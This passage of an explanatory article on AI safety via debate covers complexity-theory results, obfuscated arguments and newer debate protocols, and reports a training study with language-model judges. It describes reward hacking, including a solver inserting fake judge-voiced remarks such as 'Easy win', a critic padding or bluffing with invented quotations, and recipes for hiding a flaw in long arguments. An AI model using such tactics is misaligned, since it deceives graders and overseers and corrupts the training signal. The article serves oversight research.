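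The converse also holds. A judge who reads so few bits can consult only a polynomial number of places across all possible runs, so a table of polynomial size can describe all its behavior. The questions that a judge can decide by reading on the order of log *n* bits are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly, where "/poly" allows a fixed advice string of polynomial length for each question length.

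According to the paper's conclusion, the judge needs around 20 queries for a million-bit question, however complex the problem. The theorem supports a slightly weaker claim. If the judge's calculation takes *n*² gates, for example, the judge reads 43 bits rather than 23, which is still very few. The theorem caps how much the judge reads, but the transcript can be enormous. Its length is still limited, because the debaters can drop any round that the judge would never consult. With 23 readings, that leaves at most 2²³ rounds, or about eight million. Holland and colleagues find that longer transcripts give debaters more room to influence the judge beyond the verdict.

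### Unlimited debaters and perfect checks

The 2018 and 2026 theorems both assume that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, Alice needs the correct count before she makes her first claim, and the fastest method that Irving and colleagues mention takes roughly 2⁵⁰ steps to count the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰. The judge does only 100 additions and one test. If both debaters have limited computing power, the dishonest one may be able to make claims that take more computation to answer than the honest one can do.

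Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the first of these assumptions for a narrower class of tasks. If doing the task takes T steps, their honest debater needs only on the order of T log T steps, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computation. The judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, regardless of T. They suggest using the method to train a model to write legal contracts, where a human rater would see only a few sentences however long the contract was.

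| | Honest debater's effort | Judge's share | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | Unlimited | Reads the whole exchange | PSPACE |
| Debate query complexity (2026) | Unlimited | Reads on the order of log *n* bits | PSPACE/poly |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Slightly more than doing the task | Asks for a fixed number of human judgements | Tasks whose reasoning a person could check by reading all of it |

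This kind of debate works only if the AI system can write out its reasoning in a document short enough for a very patient person, in principle, to check from beginning to end. Debate saves that person nearly all of the reading, but it can't be used for questions, such as the largest prime counts, for which no such document exists.

The 2023 model also allows for disagreement among human raters. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because she considers its method flawed. She must state what share of raters would agree with her, say three quarters. If Bob disputes her figure, the judge asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to it.

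The number of raters doesn't depend on the length of the review, but it can still be far more than anyone would pay for. It grows with K², where K measures how far a small shift in human answers can move the final result. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, the judge must check Alice's figure to within 1/600, which takes about 20 million answers per dispute according to the formula. A tighter proof might reduce this, but measuring opinion that finely would still take tens of thousands of answers.

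Debate uses a second debater because nobody can write human judgement down as a formula. Complexity theorists have known since 1992 how a single untrusted system could prove the answer to any PSPACE problem to a weak checker, but Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that the method fails when some steps of the calculation require asking a person. Adding an opponent restores the result, but debate then assumes that the two systems are equally able and have the right incentives, and that one of them is truthful. Chen and colleagues doubt that this is realistic.

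A single AI system is enough when a small share of wrong human answers would not change a calculation's result, because the checker can inspect answers at random. If at least 1% of the answers would have to be wrong to change the result, 300 random checks will find an error in a wrong result about 95% of the time. When the result depends on every answer, random checks don't help, and a theorem that Chen and colleagues cite rules out any efficient method with one system. In a debate, an able opponent can point the checker to the one wrong answer among a million.

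The opponent's freedom to choose the step also makes debate sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge who is right about 99,999 steps in every 100,000 will get about ten wrong in an argument of a million steps. A dishonest Bob can point to a correct step that the judge will reject, and a dishonest Alice can put her false step where the judge will accept it. The judge's average accuracy is then a poor guide to how often the verdict is right. This hardly matters when the step is a logic gate, which anyone can check, but it matters a great deal when the step is a question such as whether a study has a methodological flaw. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can tolerate a judge who is wrong about some fixed set of questions.

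Mistakes do further damage when developers use the verdicts for training. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, the debaters don't know the judge's standards and have to learn them from one verdict per debate. For any number *d* greater than 1, there are problems on which the best learner gives at most *d* wrong answers if every verdict is sound, but on the order of *d* × *k* if *k* verdicts are unsound. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for each example, the error rate eventually falls to about the rate of wrong labels, but with debate it may never fall that far. The paper also describes problems that opposing debaters can never learn, although two debaters who cooperated to get the most information out of the judge would make only a fixed number of mistakes.

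## Claims that cost more to answer than to make

A debater can use up the honest side's claims by making only true statements. Suppose Nora has nearly persuaded her mother that a used car is sound. Sam then shows that the mileage on the dashboard fell between two annual inspections, which suggests that someone tampered with it. In fact a garage replaced the dashboard, and Nora can prove this with three documents, but she needs three claims to answer Sam's one. If she has only two left, her mother will probably refuse the car.

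Kovařík and Carey call this stalling and build it into feature debate. They take a question whose true answer is 1 and multiply it by a factor that depends on two more features, a problem and a fix. The factor is 0 if the problem is present without the fix, and 1 otherwise. The problem is too unlikely to affect the judge's first estimate. When the dishonest debater reveals it, the estimate drops to 0 and recovers only when the honest debater reveals the fix. A question can contain several such problems, and a fix can consist of *k* facts that the honest debater must reveal one by one.

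Whether a larger cap helps depends on how many problems the opponent can raise. Suppose Nora needs four claims for her own case and three to answer each problem Sam raises. If Sam has only two problems to raise, ten claims are enough for her. (If Sam speaks last, she has to present her answers before he raises the problems, which she can do in a feature debate because both sides know every fact.) If Sam has a new problem for every turn, a higher cap lets him raise more of them.

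| Claims per side | Claims Nora needs if Sam has two problems | Claims she lacks | Claims Nora needs if Sam has a problem for every turn | Claims she lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 34 | 24 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 64 | 44 |

Even if each problem took only one claim to dispel, an endless supply would leave Nora four claims short at every cap.

High-level claims would help Nora because she could say in one claim that a garage replaced the dashboard and that the records prove it, leaving Sam to dispute a particular record. But Sam could also make high-level claims, including false ones that rest on many steps, and Nora would have to know which step to dispute. Kovařík and Carey also suggest a separate debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but they warn that this might be harder to judge than the original question.

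### The physics debates

In 2019, a team at OpenAI studied the problem using human debaters, and *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the debates. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require little mathematics but a careful understanding of the concepts. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Two debaters who understood the physics argued for different answers before a judge who didn't. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide.

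Free-form debates didn't reach that standard, even with able and motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. The dishonest debater would ignore an awkward question, pretend not to understand it, or change the subject. The team therefore adopted the one-flaw rule. In each round, both debaters wrote an argument of two to four claims in at most 250 characters, then wrote objections in at most another 250. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round.

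The character limit caused trouble of its own. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, "the iceberg's displacement" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air together. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the point under attack, and the honest debater often couldn't explain the switch in the space available. The team's answer was to let a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent, one that hadn't seen the later rounds, and quote any inconsistency to the judge. Most of this questioning took place outside the text that the judge read. (Human debaters had to imitate it by going back and replaying part of the debate.)

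Barnes ran into a harder problem when she played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, it squirts equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used the Bernoulli principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. The judge might have preferred the simpler perpetual-motion argument, but the team wanted a format in which the judge decides one small claim and never has to weigh two large arguments against each other.

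### How to hide a flaw from both sides

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know that its conclusion is false but neither knows which few of its many steps are flawed. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Their recipe for such an argument starts with the answer the debater has to defend. The debater looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, repeating the process for each of these two statements. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has gathered enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

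Barnes and Christiano give an example in formal logic. Let F be the false conclusion and A a statement with an even chance of being true. The dishonest debater claims "A" and "if A, then F". One of these must be false, but finding out which requires knowing whether A is true. The debater then splits each claim in two using another uncertain statement, B for one claim and C for the other.

| Claim | When it is false |
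|---|---|
| If B, then A | A is false and B is true |
| If "if B, then A" holds, then A | A and B are both false |
| If C, then "if A, then F" | A and C are both true |
| If "if C, then (if A, then F)" holds, then "if A, then F" | A is true and C is false |

In every case, exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Ten levels of splitting produce 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

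A judge can't easily tell such an argument from an honest one, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew up each had about 30 claims with less than half of their branches worked out. The debaters' probabilities for the final claims differed by at most about four percentage points (100% versus 96%). To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed at least 99% confidence in a claim about unfamiliar physics, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to ask.

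The team reports that it could build convincing obfuscated arguments for every physics question it had been studying. That is good evidence that such arguments are easy to make, but weaker evidence about how often they would win. The team gave no accuracy figures for them, and when someone asked in the discussion under the post whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically". The tactic also mattered less in free-form debates, because a dishonest debater had simpler tricks.

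### Why more rounds don't help

When Alice and Bob argued about how many primes lie in a range, each extra round doubled the range they could cover, because Bob always knew which half Alice had miscounted. If Bob has to guess, each extra round halves his chance of reaching the mistake. With 1,024 final claims and one flaw, a debate that follows one path by guessing has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the flaw.

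Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that its makers created by multiplying two secret primes. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. But if the honest debater could always tell which, they could keep narrowing the range until they had factored the number. (Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular argument to work on a judge, because the honest side could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for them.)

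A larger error doesn't help the honest debater for long. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the debaters can count numbers of some kind exactly over short ranges but can only estimate the count over long ones. Suppose the dishonest debater overstates a count by eight and spreads the excess evenly over the two halves of the range. The honest debater can't tell that either half is wrong, so picks one at random. Each such choice halves the expected excess, which is less than 0.01 after ten halvings. By the time the debaters reach a range short enough to count, the dishonest debater's figure for it is almost certainly correct.

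Extra time helps if the debaters spend it checking more steps, but the time they need grows with the length of the argument. To have an even chance of finding one flaw among a million steps by checking at random, they must check half a million. A reader of the 2020 post suggested that each side write out its whole argument beforehand and let the other quote from it. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write out, a restriction that also applies to doubly-efficient debate. This restriction can be severe. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a calculation that is short in the AI system's terms may be far too long to write out in a form a person can judge. Human experts have a similar difficulty when they know something from long experience and can't reduce it to steps a layperson could check.

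Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate can establish an argument only if the argument is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. Later protocols focus on robust arguments.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks it into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. (The protocol dates from 2025. The version of July 2026 corrects an error in its main theorem, which came from an earlier definition of stability.)

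1. Alice states her answer to a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice lists sub-claims that together settle the question. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims, which also fixes a probability for each one separately.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
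4. The debaters break that sub-claim down in the same way, and continue until they reach a claim that the judge can decide.
5. If Alice named the right direction, she gains the size of Bob's error. If she named the wrong one, she loses that amount.

Alice also gains or loses in the earlier rounds, depending on whether Bob's new probabilities agree with the one he gave before.

Suppose Alice offers an obfuscated argument with 100 sub-claims. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the conclusion is false and gives each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining case, so her average gain is zero. Under the older rules, Bob lost if he couldn't find the flaw. Here he only has to be honest about his uncertainty, and Alice has to show where he is wrong.

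The same move would let Bob deny a true conclusion. If all 100 sub-claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, Bob can say that exactly one is false and that he doesn't know which. His probability for the conclusion is then completely wrong, but his probability for each sub-claim is off by only one percentage point, so Alice gains almost nothing by exposing him. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest side's argument to be stable. If each sub-claim's answer has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then, however the errors combine,

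chance that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × ε.

The number *ρ* measures how fragile the argument is. It is 100 in the example above, where one error anywhere overturns the conclusion. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. Overturning the conclusion would take errors in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. Here *ρ* is 4, and Bob can't deny the conclusion outright without being off by at least 25 percentage points on some study, which Alice can then pick. The stakes also grow by a factor of *ρ* each round, so that Alice gains more when Bob's error is exposed than she lost in earlier rounds.

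If Alice answers honestly, knows the truth of every sub-claim and has a stable argument, her expected payoff is at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) against any Bob, where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. And for every strategy Alice might use, there is some Bob who can hold her average payoff to roughly

(share of questions she answers correctly) ÷ *ρ*^(*d*+1).

Wrong answers therefore lower Alice's payoff. This upper limit doesn't depend on stability, so an unstable argument may make her lose a debate she deserves to win, but on average she can't gain from a false answer.

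The guarantee has several limits:

- **It is an average over many questions.** The verdict in any one debate may be wrong.
- **Bob's strategy depends on Alice's.** She commits to a strategy and he finds the best response, an arrangement that game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.
- **Bob's work grows very fast with the number of sub-claims.** The bound on it for *q* sub-claims includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and over a billion for ten.
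- **The proof doesn't say how to train Bob.** It constructs his strategy with a procedure that needs the correct answers, so it shows only that a good and fairly compact strategy exists.

Exceptions must also be very rare. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, the theorem guarantees that Alice will answer more than 95% of questions correctly only if her argument is unstable on at most about one question in 25,600. It also allows her to be unable to answer the sub-claims, but no more often than that.

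### A cap on fragility

The protocol Li and colleagues published in 2026 is simpler and removes several of these limits. Alice again breaks the question into sub-claims, but this time she also says whether each one is true. Bob may object that her argument is too fragile, and if he is right, she loses. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, using weights he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. At the bottom level, the judge checks the one remaining claim.

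Li and colleagues take the example of a claim that is true if most of the papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them, or two thirds, are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers meet that description, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false statement, even if he has no idea which papers are bad. If Alice lists only 50 papers, a single false statement can be enough to make the claim look true, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

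| Papers Alice says support the claim | Fewest false statements if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 75 | 26 | 35% | 2.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column gives the fractional block sensitivity, which is one divided by the chance of finding a false statement. To calculate it, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible total for all the sub-claims under that condition. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, and the total is 66/17, or 3.9. If the conclusion needs every one of *n* sub-claims, each must have a weight of 1, and the total is *n*. The sensitivity is also the smallest *ρ* for which the argument is stable.

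Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she is wrong about have a combined weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1 divided by the sensitivity. The weights can be unequal. If the conclusion also depends on one large trial being sound, the trial gets a weight of 1, the total rises to 4.9, and Bob checks the trial about 20% of the time. He therefore has at least a 20% chance of catching Alice, whether she is lying about the trial or the papers.

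At each level, a debate about a false claim has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of moving to another false claim, so after *d* levels the judge catches the lie with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. If every claim rests on 99 others and the argument has three levels, an exhaustive search would have to check 99³ claims, or about 970,000. If the sensitivity *ρ* is at most 4 at each level, a single debate over the same argument catches a lie at least one time in 64 (4³). At that minimum rate, reaching a 95% chance takes 191 debates, each ending with one human judgement.

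So a format can limit how fragile an argument is without limiting the number of claims. Alice's arguments from 66 papers and from 50 both contain 99 sub-claims, so a cap on claims would allow both or neither. With a limit of 4 on sensitivity, the argument from 66 papers passes and the argument from 50 fails. A chain of only ten steps that must all hold also fails, since its sensitivity is 10. A cap on claims would cut short an argument like Nora's case for the used car, which rested on ten small signs. A limit on sensitivity would allow it if a few of the signs could be wrong without changing the conclusion.

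The format's designer chooses the limit, and a looser limit makes the task larger. A sensitivity of 50 at three levels would permit the argument from 50 papers, but it would increase the scale of the task from 64 to 125,000.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Sensitivity-based debate |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's task | Estimate how likely each sub-claim is | Measure the argument's fragility and choose a sub-claim at random |
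| Who chooses the next sub-claim | Alice | Bob |
| Guarantee | On average over many questions | On every question, with enough repetitions |
| When honesty is the best strategy | When Bob responds well to Alice's strategy | Whatever the other debater does |
| Arguments it accepts | Stable ones | The same ones |

Both protocols still assume that an honest Alice can answer the sub-claims correctly. The newer theorem also treats the judge's answers as correct by definition. But if the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true final claims, an honest Alice wins all 191 repetitions of the debate only about 15% of the time. The designers could let her lose a few, but a liar may lose as few as 1.6% of the debates, and distinguishing that rate from 1% would take thousands more debates.

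### What no protocol of this kind can avoid

Li and colleagues also prove that the number of checks can't fall much further. Suppose every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*. A checker who wants to be right with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whether the conclusion is true or false, must then ask the judge at least

(1 − 2ε) × *ρ*ᵈ

questions. With *ρ* = 4, three levels and 95% reliability, this comes to 58 questions, compared with the protocol's 191.

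The proof depends on a set of final claims that the checker seldom asks about and that would overturn the conclusion if they were false. When the sensitivity is high, such a set always exists. In the example of 50 papers, if a checker reads 25, any of the other 25 could be the false one. If two sets of judge's answers differ only on the claims in such a set, the checker can't tell them apart unless it asks about one of those claims.

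This lower bound assumes that the final claims are all different questions, since otherwise one answer could settle many of them. It also treats human judgement as a black box, so the checker can ask questions and hear answers but can't use how the judge arrives at them. The single-system proofs for PSPACE require access to that process. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could have such access, because it would mean being able to "read the code" of human judgement.

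They see more hope in Bob's own abilities. In the proof, Bob learns whether a final claim is true only by asking, and his questions count towards the total. A real Bob might be able to solve the same problems as Alice, and a protocol that used this might do better, but nobody has found one yet.

For now, correct but fragile arguments lose under these guarantees. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a bare majority that makes it true. If Alice says 50, Bob objects that her argument is too fragile. If she says 66 to avoid that objection, she is lying about 16 papers, and repeated checks will find one of the lies. Li and colleagues defend excluding such arguments by saying that people should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgement at every step and fails if one judgement is wrong.

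That defence is persuasive for empirical questions with plenty of separate evidence, but not for mathematics, where a proof can be correct and still depend on every line. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest dividing the work: debaters would prove their mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and use debate for the rest. They call it an optimistic hope that every important question falls into one of these two groups. Barnes and Christiano were more pessimistic in 2020. They believed that many important decisions have no argument that is either small enough or robust enough. For example, an error in any one of many steps could have undermined their honest physics arguments, so a strict limit on fragility would probably have rejected those arguments along with the false ones.

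## Word and turn limits with language-model judges

Protocols that narrow an argument down to one claim need the judge to decide that claim correctly. Language-model judges make systematic mistakes, and a debater in training gets many chances to find them. One is verbosity bias, a tendency to favour longer arguments regardless of merit. If a judge has this bias, a word limit can make its verdicts more accurate, even though the limit leaves less room for good arguments.

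The most direct evidence comes from a training study that Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026. They studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which one model attempts a task, a second model grades the attempt, and training makes highly graded behavior more common. The main danger is reward hacking, where the model being trained learns to exploit the grader's errors, so its grades rise while its work stays the same or gets worse.

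### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

In this study, Alice solves a mathematics problem and Bob criticises her solution. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both parts under different instructions. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stays fixed during training. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, and each has a known answer. On its own, the judge correctly solved 66.7% of the validation problems, which were held back from training. Alice started slightly below the judge's level and soon passed it.

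A debate has four steps.

1. Alice reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the solution, reasons in private, and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads the solution and the critique and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. Alice's reward is the share of the eight votes that favour her, and Bob's is the remainder. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

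The word limit applied to Bob's critique and, in a longer format, to Alice's reply, but never to her solution. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The instructions stated the limit, and a debater who exceeded it lost reward in proportion to the excess but did not forfeit the debate.

The known answers played no part in debate training. Kenton and colleagues used them to measure how often Alice's final answer was right, which is different from judge accuracy. To measure the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

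(TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The table gives invented figures for 100 solutions, of which 70 are right.

| Judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge accuracy | MCC |
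|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 65 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 85% | 0.63 |
| Fooled by Alice | 70 of 70 | 28 of 30 | 72% | 0.22 |
| Fooled by Bob | 5 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 35% | 0.15 |

A judge that accepts nearly every solution still has fairly high accuracy, because most of the solutions are right, but its MCC is low. The MCC falls when either debater learns to exploit the judge, so Kenton and colleagues used a falling MCC as their sign of reward hacking.

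### Training with and without a critic

When Alice trained with the judge and no critic, her reward kept rising while the judge's MCC and her own accuracy fell. She began to write comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who did not exist in this format. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

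In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Alice observed that any of the 2⁷ = 128 subsets of the first seven letters might remain, and assumed that letter 9 is always typed next. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may receive it after typing some of the others. The correct answer is 704. The judge accepted Alice's solution, which contains the remarks "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win".

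With a word-limited critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

| What Alice trained with | Runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge and word-limited critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| The known answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Training with the known answers gives a rough upper limit. The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between that limit and training with the judge only:

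(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

Two percentage points is a small gain, and Kenton and colleagues consider it less important than that accuracy held up as training continued. Researchers need an answer key to find the peak of a training run. Without one, they may train well past the peak, and in the runs without a critic, Alice got worse after that point.

Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. Training was also slower in debate, because they made the learning rate four times lower to keep the two-player game stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning could delay reward hacking by itself, so the critic may not be the only cause of the delay.

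### What an unlimited critic did

Those results compare a word-limited critic with no critic. Kenton and colleagues observed a critic without a limit only in preliminary experiments, where Bob's critiques grew much longer and he was soon winning on almost every problem. They attribute this to the judge's verbosity bias, and think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge by default unless designers restrict the players.

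A critic who nearly always wins also stops Alice from learning, because she gets the same reward, say 5% of the votes, whether her solution is right or wrong.

Another of their experiments suggests why a critic might learn so quickly to pad its critiques, which requires no knowledge of the problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, reward hacking developed faster. They compared how well different kinds of learning carried over to new problems and concluded that a model can learn to convince a judge more easily than it can learn correct mathematics. They suggest this is because a judge's errors may be much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

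But the preliminary runs don't show that length alone persuaded the judge. A longer critique can also contain more objections, and a judge who wrongly accepts one of them may reject a correct solution. A cleaner test would give the judge two critiques that make the same points at different lengths. *MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does list length bias among the known faults of language models that grade essays. Whether padding or extra objections swayed the judge may not matter much for training, because a word limit restricts both.

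Kenton and colleagues also object to their own remedy because a tight limit can prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error fully, even when that would help the judge. They call for other ways to balance the game that don't restrict what the critic can express.

An invented example shows how the two effects oppose each other. Suppose a judge starts with log-odds of +2 that Alice is right and subtracts 0.01 for every word of criticism, regardless of content. Bob's criticism always fills the word limit. A quarter of Alice's errors take at most 50 words to explain, half at most 100, three quarters at most 150, and all at most 250.

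| Word limit | Judge's probability that a correct solution is right | Errors Bob has room to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82% | 25% |
| 100 | 73% | 50% |
| 150 | 62% | 75% |
| 250 | 38% | 100% |
| 500 | 5% | 100% |

The best limit here is just under 200 words. Above 200, the judge starts to reject correct solutions, and the further the limit falls below 200, the more errors Bob has to leave unexplained. In practice, the best limit would depend on how long the errors take to explain and how biased the judge is, and it could be higher with a better judge.

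### Comparing 50, 100 and 150 words

Kenton and colleagues did one training run at each limit and a fourth with a different prompt for Bob. They report that training went similarly at all three limits and reached similar peak accuracy, so they pooled the runs and did not give accuracy by limit. The debate runs differed from one another about as much as repeated runs of the version without a critic. One run per limit is too few to show whether 50 words is better or worse than 150, but the results suggest that any difference is small for these problems and this judge.

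In the run with a 100-word limit, the researchers also checked whether the contest between the debaters had settled. A steady win rate could also mean that both sides were improving at the same pace, so they paired each Alice with Bobs from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice improved against a fixed Bob for roughly the first 40% of training, and Bob improved against a fixed Alice for roughly the first quarter. After that, neither debater made consistent progress, and the two did not appear to be cycling through strategies.

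At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate, although Alice's accuracy stayed stable. These changes in Bob were observed in transcripts, not measured. They may mean that 150 words is close to the most this judge can handle. But 150 was the highest limit in the study, so limits could stop working anywhere above it.

Even with the limit, Bob learned to dispute correct solutions. Early in training, he often confirmed them if his instructions told him to, but late in training he rarely conceded under any instructions, because he earned nothing by agreeing with Alice. He mainly pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing, or quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. Quibbling sometimes won him a few of the eight votes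 but rarely a majority.

A short critique can be enough to expose some errors. In one debate with a 100-word limit, Alice had to find the smallest value of an expression involving three positive numbers. She worked out a minimum for their sum and assumed the sum could equal it. Like Sam with a single faulty component, Bob needed only one claim to prove his case. He replied that, at that value, the equation whose solutions should be the three numbers has only one real solution, so no such numbers exist. The judge checked his objection and correctly rejected Alice's answer.

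Short critiques can also contain bluffs. In another debate, Alice correctly solved a problem about logarithms, and Bob accused her of contradicting herself in a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and ruled for Alice. A judge that can do the mathematics is partly protected against bluffs even without a word limit on the critic, but in more important uses the judge may not be able to check the work.

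Under the one-flaw rule, Bob would win by exposing any false step. His job is harder here because the judge has to decide whether Alice's final answer is correct, and flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. A judge who sees the flaw may still have to work out the answer on its own. Kenton and colleagues say this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, which is that finding one error is much easier than working out the answer.

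To test how well Bob could learn to convey the truth, they also held Alice's model fixed and trained Bob alone, using the known answers. When they rewarded him for classifying her solutions himself, he became reasonably good at it. When they rewarded him for leading the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to change its mind.

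Limiting length does not by itself prevent reward hacking. In an experiment without a critic, Kenton and colleagues had Alice write her solution as numbered steps, each with a character limit, hoping that small steps would be easier for the judge to check. Instead, her accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the formatting rules took effort away from the mathematics. Their preliminary debates with a non-learning critic did no better than training without a critic. The word limit seems useful because it restrains a critic who is learning alongside Alice and would otherwise overwhelm the judge.

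### Giving Alice a reply

Kenton and colleagues expected an extra turn to matter most to a judge that could not solve the problems alone. To test this, they switched off the judge's private reasoning and made it answer in fewer than 50 words. They then compared three formats: a solution alone, a solution with a critique, and a solution with a critique and a reply from Alice.

The weakened judge's MCC held up best when Alice could reply, less well with only a critique, and worst with neither. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With a reply, training under the weakened judge made Alice nearly as accurate as training under the standard judge with only a critique. Adding the reply improved accuracy even though Alice's solutions then received a smaller share of the training. The method trains on one randomly chosen turn per problem, so her solution gets about a third of the training in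 a three-turn debate and half in a two-turn debate.

In preliminary experiments, a reply brought no advantage with the standard judge. The researchers' explanation is that the critique alone had already kept the judge's performance up. An extra turn may therefore be worth adding only when the judge still makes mistakes that a reply can correct.

The transcripts show some of those mistakes. Against the weakened judge, Bob relied on bluffs. He invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. These claims easily swayed the judge, and Alice had no further turn in which to deny them. In one three-turn debate, Bob vaguely urged the judge to examine Alice's use of calculus. She replied that her calculation was standard and explained in a few lines what it established, and the judge ruled correctly.

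In her replies, though, Alice used capital letters and bold type and accused Bob of misconduct. Kenton and colleagues call the improved judgement a tentative point in favour of extra turns, but say that these are not the behaviours they had hoped for. The experiment also can't separate the value of answering Bob from the value of speaking last or having more words, since a reply provides all three.

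Essay grading offers another example of what can happen when one side has no reply. Keramati and colleagues built a system in which an advocate describes an essay's strengths, a sceptic responds with its weaknesses, and a judge scores the essay after reading both. They examined 173 scores that were more than one point away from the average of two human raters who roughly agreed with each other, and 146 were too low.

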